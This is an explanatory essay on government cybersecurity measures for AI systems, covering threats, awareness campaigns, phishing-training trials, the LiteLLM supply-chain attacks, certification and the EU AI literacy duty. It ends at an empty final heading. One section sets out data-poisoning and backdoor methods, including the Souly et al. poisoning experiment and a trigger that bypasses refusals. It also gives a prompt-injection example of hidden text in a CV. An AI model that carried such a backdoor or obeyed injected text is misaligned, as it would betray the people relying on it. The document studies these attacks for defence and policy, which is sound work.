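# Government measures for the cybersecurity of AI systems: awareness, supplier dependence and certification

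## What has to be protected, and why governments step in

The cybersecurity of AI systems means protecting them against people who want to steal, corrupt, take control of or disable them. An AI system is software built around one or more trained models, together with its data, prompts, the tools it can use and the machines it runs on. This is separate from using AI to attack other computers, and from the wider question of whether an AI system behaves well when nobody is tampering with it.

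The companies that build and run AI systems do most of the work of protecting them. Governments add to this by telling people about the risks, limiting reliance on suppliers they distrust or might lose, and having products or organisations checked against security requirements. Authorities in Europe, the United Kingdom, the United States, Singapore and China have all tried some mix of these measures.

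### The parts an attacker can reach

An AI system is built around a model, which is a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model does its task well. The software around the model is ordinary and has the usual weaknesses. *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, which Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) opened for comment in 2024, lists models, data, prompts, software, documentation and logs among the assets to protect. Because they would be useful to a thief, the list also includes developers' own assessments of what their models can do wrong.

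An attacker can go after any of the following:

- Training data. Companies collect much of it from the public web, where anyone can publish. Data poisoning means planting material there so that a model learns a behaviour the attacker wants. Someone could, for instance, put up pages in which an odd phrase always precedes praise for one brand of medicine, in the hope that a future model will repeat the praise whenever the phrase turns up. A hidden behaviour of this kind, dormant until its trigger appears, is a backdoor.
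- Weights. Whoever copies them has the model. An intruder with an administrator's stolen password could download the file and run the model elsewhere, out of sight of the company that made it. With an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, there is nothing to steal, and the worry becomes whether somebody altered the file on the way.
- Prompts. A model receives its instructions and the documents it is working on as one stream of text, and it does not reliably keep them apart. Prompt injection exploits this. A job applicant hides a line in white letters in a CV, telling the screening system to rank the candidate first.
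- Connected tools. If the system can send email or query a database, a successful injection produces a wrong action instead of a wrong answer. The connections can also be faulty in themselves. Shriki (2026), in *Off Guard*, a study by the cloud security company Wiz, described a flaw in LiteLLM, a widely used program that links applications to AI models. An arbitrary access token was enough to open a session with the part of the program that handles tools, and the flaw was exploitable on hundreds of installations open to the internet.
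- Software components. Developers assemble AI systems from packages that other people maintain. In May 2026 attackers published a malicious version of the Python package for using the models of the French company Mistral AI, in a campaign that hit more than 170 other packages. The malware ran as soon as a program loaded the package, as LiteLLM explained when it told its own users that they were safe.
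- Hosting. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, reported in Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials in July. It found no sign of tampering with the public models.

Many of these threats predate AI. A stolen password works against an AI company the same way it works against a bank, and general cybersecurity rules already apply. Poisoning and prompt injection are different because there is no faulty line of code to repair.

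### How little poison is enough

Researchers used to describe poisoning by the share of the training data that an attacker controls, and they typically assumed 0.1%. That was reassuring for large models, because 0.1% of their training data is a lot of text for an attacker to control. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), it is 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

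*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption. The team, from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest had more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of normal text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred tokens of random gibberish. These documents were meant to train the model to write normally until the trigger appears and produce nonsense after it. The team also varied the amount of clean text somewhat and ran each set-up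 three times, training 72 models in total.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The team measured success by perplexity, which is roughly how improbable a piece of text is. An increase of 50 already means visibly damaged output, and in the successful runs the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The attack worked just as well on the largest model, even though the share was about twenty times smaller.

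The same pattern held in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller round of training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

The experiment leaves open how worried a government should be. The team had models produce gibberish on command because this is easy to measure, but such an attack is only a nuisance. They did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first round of training survives the safety training that companies apply afterwards. In a side experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Commercial models are also far larger than the largest model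 tested, which had 13 billion parameters. Anthropic's more basic objection, in its own summary, is that attackers have mostly struggled to get any text into a training set, and one who could guarantee the inclusion of a single page could simply make it longer.

These are good reasons not to treat the result as a recipe for an attack, but it does mean that size alone can't be assumed to protect large models. Customers may also struggle to detect a backdoor, because a backdoored model behaves normally in any test that doesn't contain the trigger. Some tests are designed to find hidden behaviour, but their limits matter a great deal to governments deciding whether to trust foreign models.

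### Why the market leaves security short

A company that could lose its weights or its customers has strong reason to protect them, so government involvement needs an explanation. Three reasons are usually given, and each corresponds loosely to one of the measures.

Some users do not know the risk they are running. Shriki scanned roughly 3,000 LiteLLM installations on the public internet and found that nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no login. The people who run such servers are not novices, and a scan cannot show whether they were unaware of the risk or in a hurry. The difference matters because awareness campaigns only help people who are unaware. Campaigns work best when those people can act on what they learn and would bear the loss themselves. An office worker who learns about prompt injection, for example, still cannot fix the assistant that her employer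 bought.

Some buyers know the risk but can't tell which product is more secure. If two AI services look alike and one costs more because its maker spent money on security, buyers pick the cheaper one. The careful maker earns no return on that spending and cuts it the next year. Economists call this a market for lemons, after used cars with hidden defects. DSIT found a similar problem among organisations adopting AI, many of which had no clear idea what security to expect from developers. The department hoped that a common standard would let outside firms test products against it and let developers compete on security. Its draft later became a European standard. Certification is the natural remedy because it makes a hidden quality visible, but it fails if the certificate measures something other than resistance to attack or if buyers never ask for one.

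The last reason is that a failure harms people outside the contract. A hospital choosing an AI supplier weighs its own losses, but it has less reason to weigh those of patients whose records leak or of other hospitals that attackers reach through the same software. Economists call these harms externalities. Better information does not remove them, because the hospital may understand the danger and still not pay to prevent it. On the largest scale, DSIT warned of national security consequences if services that rely on AI failed or were compromised by an attacker.

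Supplier rules solve only part of this last problem, and I think the match between reasons and measures is loosest here. They address the harm to outsiders when a foreign government compels a supplier to do damage, or when the supply stops. If every hospital sensibly picks the same cheap supplier, the country ends up with a single point of failure that no hospital chose, and a restriction can help with that. It does nothing about carelessness by a trusted domestic supplier, which hurts outsiders just as much. The standard remedies for carelessness are legal liability and compulsory minimum requirements. Certification, once a government makes it compulsory, therefore also addresses part of the problem that this argument seems to assign to supplier rules.

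### Who does the checking

Conformity assessment is any procedure that shows whether a product, service or organisation meets stated requirements. The procedures differ mainly in who carries them out.

In a self-declaration, the maker examines its product and takes responsibility for stating that it meets the requirements. This is cheap and fast, but its value depends on what happens to makers who declare falsely. In third-party testing, a laboratory independent of both maker and buyer tests the product and reports the results, which apply to the item tested. Certification adds a decision: an independent body reviews the evidence, concludes that the product meets the requirements and issues a certificate, normally for a limited time. In accreditation, an authoritative body, often a single national one, confirms that a laboratory or certifier is competent and impartial. Strictly speaking,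 then, products are not accredited, though an accredited certifier can certify them.

Two other terms recur in European law. An assurance level describes how thoroughly examiners checked a product and how skilled an attacker they assumed. Under a presumption of conformity, authorities treat a requirement as met once a product satisfies a named standard, holds a named certificate or complies with another named law.

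What the examiners look at also matters. ISO 27001, an international standard, covers how an organisation manages information security. SOC 2, which comes from the American accounting profession, is an auditor's report on a service company's controls, although companies tend to advertise it as a certification. An organisation can pass both and still ship bad software, as one supplier of AI software did in 2026.

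### LiteLLM, attacked twice

LiteLLM lets a developer reach more than 100 AI services through one interface. It had over 95 million downloads a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise* (2026). It handles the access keys for every service it connects to, which made it attractive to attackers, as a researcher explained in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks*.

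The attackers reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a security tool that scans for known vulnerabilities. LiteLLM's automated release process ran Trivy and always installed the newest version without checking that it was genuine, according to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*. A criminal group known as TeamPCP had already corrupted Trivy, and the corrupted scanner copied the credentials it found in the release process. On 24 March, the attackers used those credentials to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public repository from which Python developers install packages. The malware gathered cloud credentials, database passwords and other keys, and sent them to a web address made to resemble LiteLLM's own. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) put the exposure at about 40 minutes, but advised anyone who had installed the package during a window of more than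 five hours to check their machines.

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process and began to sign its container images (ready-to-run copies of the program) so that users could verify where they came from. In October it was attacked again by another route. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the second attack to 27 May, when a master key for an internal tool was added to a public repository by mistake. Staff noticed quickly, removed the file and marked the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it. On 10 October an attacker used the key to gain owner-level control of LiteLLM's code repositories, and on 21 October LiteLLM's official process built, signed and published a malicious release.

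Users downloaded that release about 49,000 times, and within four and a half hours of the upload the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to, according to Wiz's analysis, as reported in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Attackers who do this usually want to run AI services at the victim's expense. The number of downloads is not a count of victims, and by late October no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

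Better awareness may well have helped in March. Developers can "pin" a component, which means telling the installer to fetch a particular version instead of the newest one. LiteLLM's official container image pinned its components, and the customers who used it escaped. LiteLLM had not pinned Trivy. A campaign or training course can spread this habit cheaply. But some of those at risk in March had never chosen LiteLLM, because another package had installed it for them. Awareness would probably have helped less in October, because the staff already knew what an exposed key meant and what to do about it.

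The LiteLLM case reflects badly on certification, although partly for reasons specific to that company. TechInformed noted that LiteLLM's website advertised both SOC 2 and ISO 27001. Delve, the start-up that had arranged them, faced allegations of generating fake compliance data and using auditors who did not check properly. Its founder denied this and offered customers free re-audits, Digital Today reported. LiteLLM dropped Delve within a week of the March attack. In *LiteLLM + Vanta*, its chief executive, Dholakia, announced that the company would recertify through a competitor of Delve and look for independent auditors. If the allegations are true, the failure was in supervising the auditors, which is the job of accreditation.

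An honest audit might not have caught the October attack either. By May the company could offer customers a new report, which it announced in LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*. A Type 2 report describes how controls worked over a past period, and the master key leaked at the end of that month. Publishing a version normally required approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. Wang wrote that the company had relaxed this rule in the week of the October attack to get fixes out faster. Any two engineers could then start and approve a release, and the attacker held the tokens of two engineers. An auditor visiting in September would have recorded the stricter rule, though Wang added that the attacker, with an owner's powers, could have removed it anyway. Certifying the product instead of the company would be hard to keep current, since LiteLLM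 went from version 1.82 to version 1.107 between the two attacks.

Rules that screen suppliers by ownership or nationality would have made no difference. The attackers did not own LiteLLM or Trivy and had no legal power over either. They stole credentials, which they could have done to a supplier of any nationality. Rules about dependence are more relevant. A company that keeps a list of the components in its products finds out within minutes whether it has a problem, and if it can switch to an older version or another supplier, it can keep working while it replaces its keys. It would still have to replace them, because the malware in the October release ran every time Python started on an infected machine, whether or not anyone was using LiteLLM.

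## Public awareness campaigns and what trials of security training found

A campaign aimed at LiteLLM's users can be technical because they are developers. Governments aim most of their campaigns at the general public and ask for much simpler things.

The American campaign runs every October. The National Cybersecurity Alliance, a non-profit, started it in 2004 with the Department of Homeland Security and now leads it with the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The Alliance's *Cybersecurity Awareness Month 2026* (2026) recommends using strong passwords and multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone), updating software promptly and watching for suspicious messages. The European Union also holds a campaign in October. This year's focused on phishing, which is tricking people into giving away passwords or bank details,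 usually with a message that seems to come from someone they trust. The European Commission's *Click wisely* (2026) tells the story of Hilda, who lost money after following a link in a fake text from her bank. It recommends managing passwords, backing up data, adjusting privacy settings and watching for manipulation. Neither list covers the use of AI tools, though a good password also protects a chatbot account and the conversations stored in it.

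The American campaign's advice on AI tools is in a separate tip sheet, CISA's *Stay Safe Online When Using AI* (2024). Its rule for chatbots is "if you wouldn't post it on social media, don't share it with AI". CISA's reason is that AI systems learn from what users enter, though whether they do depends on the provider and the settings. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave other reasons for caution in *ChatGPT and large language models*: hackers could steal stored queries, the operator could expose them by accident, or a company with a different approach to privacy could later buy the operator.

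Other governments give more detailed advice. Malta's public IT agency, MITA, lists health and legal information, login credentials and confidential documents in its *Security Tips* among the things never to share with a chatbot. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *General AI security for everyday users* suggests typing "ACCOUNT NUMBER" instead of the real number when asking for help with a letter, and not trusting any computer commands a chatbot writes until someone knowledgeable has read them. The North Carolina Department of Information Technology's *Tips for the Safe and Responsible Use of AI* (2026) advises people to treat a chatbot's output as a first draft.

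An AI agent is a system that acts through tools, for example by sending email or buying things. CISA's tip sheet has nothing on how far to trust one, but the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre warns people who connect an assistant to their email, calendar, storage or shopping accounts that an error or manipulation could expose private information or trigger actions they did not want. The NCSC has written guidance on agents for organisations. According to DIGIT, a technology news site, the NCSC says that a human must be accountable for the decision to deploy an agent and for the access it gets, and that organisations should start with small pilots. A household could do something similar by letting an agent read the calendar for a month before letting it pay for anything.

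### What users can do and what they can't

The list of threats to AI systems that a member of the public can do something about is rather short.

| Threat | What a user can do | What the maker or operator has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential data leaks from a chatbot | Leave it out or use placeholders | Store less and protect what is stored |
| Someone takes over the user's account | Use a strong password and multifactor authentication | Require multifactor authentication and block odd logins |
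| Prompt injection | Connect fewer accounts and check important actions | Limit what the model can reach and do |
| Poisoned training data or a backdoor | Almost nothing | Vet the data and test the model |
| Theft of weights or a corrupted software component | Almost nothing | Secure the servers and the release process |

Prompt injection is a difficult case for awareness training because the user often never sees the malicious text, which sits in an email or web page she asked the assistant to read. According to the trade publication Compare the Cloud, the NCSC regards models as "inherently confusable" and recommends managing the risk through system design, by restricting what the model can access and trigger and by recording what it does. The publication itself advises small businesses to keep a human in the loop for anything that matters. This is sensible, but someone who has already approved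 many harmless actions that day will probably not read the next one very carefully.

Organisations are responsible for most of the remaining work. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* lists using secure default settings, knowing which outside models and components a system depends on, and monitoring for unusual behaviour.

### Remembering the message and acting on it

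People can remember a campaign and fully intend to follow it, but still not do so. Governments often measure recall, intention and behaviour by survey. The Communications Security Establishment Canada's *Get Cyber Safe Awareness Tracking Survey* (2026) cost about 79,000 Canadian dollars and covered attitudes, precautions and the campaign itself. The NCSC New Zealand's *Cyber Security Consumer Behaviour Tracker 2026* (2026), part of a yearly series, covers knowledge, behaviour and what stops people from changing, and is also used to test campaign material. Surveys are a reasonable way to find out whether people remember an advertisement, but a worse way to find out what they do, since respondents describe their own conduct.

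Some people say they don't use security measures they know how to use. CybSafe, a British company that sells products for changing employees' security behaviour, runs a yearly survey with the National Cybersecurity Alliance. In the latest edition, *Oh, Behave! The Annual Cybersecurity Attitudes and Behaviors Report 2026-2027*, Dobrontei (2026) reported that 21% of respondents knew how to use multifactor authentication but had never adopted it or had stopped using it. About as many knew how to make strong passwords but didn't.

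The longer series is more discouraging, because behaviour did not improve as awareness rose. In CybSafe's *Oh, Behave! The Cybersecurity Attitudes and Behaviors Report 2021-2025* (2026), awareness of multifactor authentication rose from 52% to 77% between 2021 and 2025, while regular use fell from 94% in 2022 to 53% in 2025. A 41-point fall in three years seems too large to reflect a change in habits alone, and changes in who answered or how CybSafe worded the question may explain some of it. The share of people who always install updates immediately also fell, from 44% to 31%.

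In the National Cybersecurity Alliance's *Oh Behave! The 2026 Cybersecurity Attitudes And Behaviors Report* (2026), 88% of people who had received training said it was useful, and 54% said they had become better at spotting phishing. The 54% figure is hard to interpret because people who fall for a good phishing email don't usually notice. Testing whether training works requires sending people simulated phishing emails and counting how many click.

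### The San Diego trial

The US Department of Health and Human Services recommends that medium and large healthcare organisations train staff in security every year and send them simulated phishing emails every month. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) tested almost exactly this at UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system.

The hospital sent fake phishing emails to 19,789 employees in eight monthly rounds between January and October 2023, and counted clicking the link as a failure. It had randomly divided the staff into five groups of about 3,950, which determined what people saw after clicking. The control group saw an ordinary error page and no training. The other four groups each saw a different kind of training page, with either static tips or an interactive exercise with questions, about either phishing in general or the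 email that had just fooled them. The hospital also varied the order of the emails so that a month with easy emails would not be mistaken for a success of the training.

Training helped a little. The trained groups failed 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group, so if 1,000 employees each receive one phishing email, training stops about 17 of them from clicking. After adjusting for the difficulty of each email and people's earlier failures, Ho and colleagues estimated that training reduced the odds of failing by 9.5% (95% confidence interval roughly 5% to 14%), so the effect is probably real.

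The choice of email mattered far more than the training. An email about an Outlook password fooled 1.8% of recipients, while one about a change in vacation policy fooled 30.8%. Among untrained employees, 31.0% clicked on the vacation email, compared with between 29.9% and 32.0% in the trained groups. Training worked much better against an email about a compromised login, which about 1% of trained employees and 3.4% of untrained employees clicked on, but few people fell for that email even without training.

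The share of employees who had clicked on at least one simulated phishing email rose from about 10% after the first month to 56% after the eighth. Only people who click see the training page, which is a weakness of the method. Hundreds of employees avoided the first seven emails, so they had received no training when they clicked on the eighth.

People who reached the training usually left without finishing it, completing only 24% of sessions. In each trained group, between 37% and 51% of visits lasted zero seconds, although browsers that block scripts may account for some of these. Over half of all visits ended within ten seconds. Fatigue alone does not explain the low completion rate, which was about the same on first visits (23%) as on later ones (24%).

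Among employees who received the interactive exercise, those who had completed one had 19% lower odds of failing a later phishing test than those who hadn't. But employees chose whether to finish, and careful people may be more likely both to finish exercises and to avoid phishing. Ho and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the result, because people who finished a static page did no better afterwards. That is some evidence, but finishing the exercise meant answering every question, while finishing the static page took little more than a click at the bottom. Employees completed only 16% of sessions with the general interactive exercise, against 33% with the general static page, so those who finished the interactive exercise may well have been more careful to begin with.

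The hospital's annual training, a compulsory course of videos and quizzes, did worse. Employees who had taken it in the past month failed about as often as those who were more than a year behind. However, the hospital did not randomise this part, and practically everyone in the comparison had taken the course at some point, so the comparison can't establish that the course was no better than nothing. Still, earlier studies found that people forget most of what they learn in such courses within one to five months, so if the course had been useful, those who had just taken it should have had an advantage.

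### Why earlier research was more optimistic

Many older studies found that training works well. Most of them took place in laboratories, with volunteers who had agreed to spend time on the material (15 minutes in one study), and often measured success with a quiz or by asking participants to pick out phishing emails. Some field studies reported that employees clicked on phishing emails less often over time, but without an untrained group for comparison, it is impossible to know whether the employees got better or the emails got easier to spot. Ho and colleagues also cite a study of 7,089 Korean organisations, in which those that spent more time on training had fewer security incidents. These organisations probably take other kinds of security seriously too, so the study is weak evidence that training itself reduces incidents.

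Randomised trials in real workplaces have been much less favourable. An early one by Caputo and colleagues found no significant difference between trained and untrained employees over three rounds of simulated phishing. For *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun of ETH Zurich followed more than 14,000 employees of a partner company for 15 months. Employees who got a training page after clicking later failed more often than those who got no page.

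It isn't clear why training would backfire. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a smaller follow-up from the same group, offers a possible reason. The researchers tested and interviewed 25 participants and observed that training can leave employees with misunderstandings and too much confidence. Training did reduce failures slightly in this study, but an email that only warned employees of consequences if they failed again worked just as well, according to Ho and colleagues' summary. If most of the benefit comes from the reminder, employers could send the email instead of running the training.

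Lain and colleagues had better results with a system for reporting suspicious emails. Employees' reports revealed new phishing campaigns quickly, without creating too much work for the company, and employees kept reporting over long periods. I find this more useful than the training results, because a few alert employees are enough to detect an attack, while preventing one through training requires nearly everyone to be alert. A similar system might work for AI assistants, with staff reporting when an assistant does something odd after reading a document, but the Zurich team only tested it on email.

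### How AI users behave, and whether phishing trials apply to them

The National Cybersecurity Alliance's 2026 survey covered 5,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Brazil and Singapore. It found that 80% used AI, and that 56% of those users had received no training on its security or privacy risks. Among people who used AI at work, 32% had shared sensitive company information with an AI tool without their employer knowing.

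The equivalent figure for sharing was 38% in CybSafe's (2024) survey and 43% in the 2025 edition from the National Cybersecurity Alliance. It fell to 32% in the 2026 edition, but that edition dropped Germany, Australia and Mexico and added Singapore. Many more people also use AI now, and the new users may use it for less sensitive things. Some respondents may also prefer not to admit to breaking their employer's rules. The figures are therefore better evidence that the behaviour is common than that it is becoming rarer.

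Using an unapproved tool is even more common. Microsoft's *Rise in ‘Shadow AI’ tools raising security concerns for UK organisations* reported that 71% of British employees had used consumer AI tools at work without approval, and 51% did so every week. Microsoft sells AI assistants to employers and benefits if they worry about this, but the NCSC also cited the figure in a warning, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*. CIR Magazine's *NCSC warns of growing cyber risks from ‘shadow AI’* reported that the NCSC thinks staff turn to such tools when the approved ones do not meet their needs or when the rules are unclear or too strict. Training does little to fix inadequate approved tools, but it could help with unclear rules. In the 2026 survey, 43% said that their employer had not clearly explained what they could share.

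None of the trials described above measured whether training changes what people paste into a chatbot or which accounts they connect to an agent, so the phishing trials are only indirect evidence about these behaviours. Training might work better here than against phishing. A phishing email deceives its reader, and attackers can keep improving the deception, whereas an employee who pastes a customer list into a chatbot knows what she is doing, so a plain rule has a better chance of working. But training might also work worse, because breaking the rule can save her an hour of work, while clicking on a phishing link has no such benefit.

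A small reduction in risky behaviour may also matter more for chatbot use than for phishing. In phishing, one successful click may be enough to let an attacker into the network, so it hardly matters whether 138 employees click or 121. Each paste into a chatbot exposes a separate piece of data, so a 10% reduction in pasting would prevent roughly 10% of the harm. Even an effect as small as the one in San Diego might therefore justify the training if it were cheap.

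A direct trial would not be difficult to run. An employer could randomly assign staff to a short lesson, a one-line reminder or nothing, then count how often each group sends confidential data to an AI service. Many companies already have software that detects confidential data leaving the company, and it could be used for the count. To test how staff oversee AI agents, the employer could plant harmless injected instructions in test documents and record which employees approve the resulting action.

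### Is awareness worth the money?

A well-known criticism of campaigns comes from Bada, Sasse and Nurse (2019), in *Cyber Security Awareness Campaigns*. They start from the observation that campaigns exist to change behaviour, and ask why this is so hard. Their answer draws on psychology. Personal, social and environmental factors all influence what people do online, so a campaign that supplies only information leaves most of the causes of behaviour where they were. They do not conclude that governments should give up, and argue that theories of behaviour change could make awareness work much more effective. (Nurse is now director of science and research at CybSafe, which is in that business.)

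A nurse may know that she should not put patient details into a public chatbot and still do it, because she has forty discharge letters to write, her colleagues all use the chatbot, and the approved system takes a minute to load. She would learn nothing new from another poster. More advice may even do harm. In CybSafe's surveys, the share of respondents who felt so overwhelmed by security information that they did nothing rose from 34% to 43% in three years.

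Defenders of awareness spending can reply that measuring clicks misses a campaign's effect on the people who buy software and choose its settings. If a hospital's IT manager hears a warning and makes multifactor authentication compulsory, or buys a chatbot whose maker agrees not to train on patient data, thousands of employees are safer even if they never noticed the campaign. A trial that randomises employees within one organisation can't detect this, because the manager's decision affects trained and untrained employees alike. Some official messages now address budgets more than habits. In *Cyber chief* (2026), for example, the NCSC blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed and called for urgent investment.

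This is a good argument, but the British evidence for it is thin so far. Wired-Gov's *Government publish the cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* reported that awareness of the government's Cyber Aware campaign had grown among very small businesses and charities, and that board-level engagement at large businesses had risen from 27% to 31% after a long decline. Interviews for the same survey suggested that a run of high-profile attacks had made cybersecurity a higher priority for companies. Yet there was little overall increase in insurance or in spending on staff training. According to Compare the Cloud's *UK cyber breaches survey 2026* (2026), security professionals attributed the lack of progress to reluctance rather than ignorance. One year may be too short to see purchases change, but if news of attacks on well-known companies did little to raise spending, an awareness campaign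 will struggle to do so.

The case for spending is strongest when the message is short and easy to act on. "Don't paste customer data into public chatbots, use this one instead" meets these conditions if the employer has bought a usable alternative. The case for long annual courses is much weaker, which matters for companies that train staff because of the EU's rules on AI literacy or the training clauses in the European standard that grew out of DSIT's draft. A course can satisfy an auditor while doing little to change staff behaviour, and its largest cost is usually the employees' time.

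## The European duty to support AI literacy

Most governments that want workers to understand AI offer courses but don't require employers to use them. Britain, for example, aims to train 10 million workers by 2030 and gives a government-backed digital badge to anyone who completes one of its free short courses. The European Union has made AI training a legal duty for employers. It is the only jurisdiction to do so across the whole economy, according to *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (Velasco, Pal and Schneider, 2026).

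The duty is in Article 4 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, and began to apply on 2 February 2025. In July 2026 the EU softened it, about a week before national authorities were due to start enforcing it. Employers now have to support AI literacy among their staff, whereas before they had to ensure a sufficient level of it.

### What Article 4 first required

The original text, as given in the European Commission's *Article 4*, covered providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, who use them in their work. Both had to do their best to give their staff, and anyone else operating AI on their behalf, "a sufficient level of AI literacy". They had to consider what these people already knew, where they would use the system and whom it would affect. The article had no exemption for small firms or harmless systems. It therefore applied widely, as a fifth of EU companies with ten or more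 employees used AI in 2025, according to Eurostat figures that Velasco and colleagues cite.

The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that let people deploy AI in an informed way and be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. The definition also refers to people's rights and obligations under the Act, and Cabral (2025), a legal scholar at the University of Minho, used this to argue that the literacy duty in Article 4 has a narrower scope. The Act creates obligations only for certain kinds of AI system, such as those it classes as high-risk and those that must be recognisable as AI. Cabral concluded that Article 4 could not apply to other systems, such as spam filters, because there are no rights or obligations to understand. This reading is hard to sustain because lawmakers later described the original duty as falling on all providers and deployers.

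The Commission explained what it expected in a set of questions and answers, the European Commission's *AI Literacy*. An organisation should, at a minimum:

- make sure its people have a general understanding of what AI is, how it works and which systems the organisation uses
- consider whether it develops AI or only uses what others have developed
- consider the risks of its systems and what employees need to know about them
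- base its training or guidance on these answers, allowing for differences in what people already know and what they use the system for

A firm whose employees used ChatGPT to translate text or write advertisements had to tell them about specific risks, such as hallucination (false output presented as fact). Asking staff to read the instructions would often not be enough. But firms did not have to test employees, obtain a certificate or appoint an AI officer, and an internal record of the training was sufficient documentation. The Commission also collected examples of other organisations' practices but warned that copying them brought no presumption of compliance, so a company could follow all of this advice and still not know whether it had done enough.

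### How far the duty reaches into security

Neither the definition nor the article mentions attackers, though "risks" is broad enough to cover prompt injection and leaked data. A careful employer who connects an AI agent to the company's email would probably include both. But employers can only include threats they know about, and those who most need the duty are the least likely to know about them. For many office uses of a chatbot, a course covering only hallucination and bias could satisfy the Commission's guidance.

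Outside proposals to fill in the details don't add much security either. Velasco and colleagues suggest three levels of training, based on how much a job involves AI and how serious the consequences are. The lowest level covers data exposure, fabricated output and bias. The highest, for people who oversee high-risk systems, adds recognising malfunctions and knowing when to override the system. No level lists deliberate manipulation by an outsider. The EU's general framework for digital skills, DigComp, may be more useful because its 2025 update covers cybersecurity awareness as well as AI literacy, according to eucen's *EU policy update digital transition*. In 2026, lawmakers named DigComp as a framework the Commission and member states could use, but employers do not have to follow it.

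The European Policy Centre's *AI literacy is not a luxury* (2026) argued for a strong duty on security grounds. It pointed to AI agents that have access to people's files and personal information, and to Moltbook, a forum for such agents where poor security left tens of thousands of users' data open to theft. Moltbook is an awkward example because its operators were responsible for its security and, as the article acknowledges, experts had already warned about it. AI literacy could have persuaded some users to avoid the forum, but it could not have fixed the forum's security.

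### Why lawmakers softened it

The European Commission first proposed removing the duty on companies. Its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (November 2025) would only have required the Commission and member states to encourage companies to train their staff. The Council, which represents national governments, also preferred encouragement. Parliament wanted to keep a weaker legal duty, and the final compromise is close to Parliament's position.

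Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, providers and deployers must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among the same people as before. They need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The Commission and member states must help them, especially smaller companies, and the Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls the result an obligation of means, which is a duty to make an effort but not to achieve a result. The original duty was already partly of this kind because it required only a company's best efforts, but those efforts had to aim at a level that nobody had defined.

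Lawmakers gave their reasons in recital 8, one of the numbered explanations at the front of the law. They wrote that a strict duty to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy would not suit every kind of organisation. They also cited data showing an extra burden, particularly for smaller enterprises, and argued that AI literacy should be a strategic priority whatever the legal obligations. The Commission's earlier version also called the duty ineffective, but lawmakers left that claim out, perhaps because it was hard to support.

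Most of the data on the burden come from a small survey described in a European Commission staff paper. The Commission questioned companies that had pledged to follow parts of the AI Act early, and got 44 responses in September 2025. Of the 37 companies that answered the question on literacy, 20 (54%) said they had incurred extra costs because they were unsure what Article 4 required, even though they had been training staff before it applied. Thirteen companies put the extra cost at up to €10,000 a year, and six put it at up to €50,000. Companies that volunteer for early compliance probably spend more on it than others, and almost half of the respondents had more than 750 employees, so the survey is weak evidence about the small firms that the recital mentions.

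The staff paper makes a better argument about uncertainty. National authorities would have had wide discretion to decide what "sufficient" meant, and businesses and public bodies said this uncertainty deterred them from using AI. A vague duty can cost a company more in legal advice than in training. Lawmakers could have defined a sufficient level, but it would have been hard to write a definition that suited both a bakery and a bank.

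*Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing from Parliament's research service (Niestadt, 2026), reports that the Commission expected its own version of the change to save €222.75 million a year, more than half of the maximum expected from all the amendments to the AI Act. The actual saving should be smaller, because the estimate assumed that the duty on companies would disappear and they still have one. The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment, on the grounds that the amendments were technical.

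The EU's data protection authorities objected to the Commission's proposal to drop the duty. In a joint opinion in January 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor recommended keeping an obligation on companies, as the National Law Review reported. According to Niestadt, the consumer organisation BEUC was also concerned about the proposal, and an association of European doctors wanted the "sufficient level" to stay. Two telecoms industry groups supported the proposal. The final text partly meets the objections.

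One of the Commission's reassurances was that a stricter rule would remain for high-risk AI systems, whose users must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training. The same law keeps this rule but postpones it until December 2027 for systems such as those used in hiring, and until August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Until then, the softened Article 4 is the only training duty in the Act that applies to the staff who run these systems.

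### A 40-person firm with a chatbot

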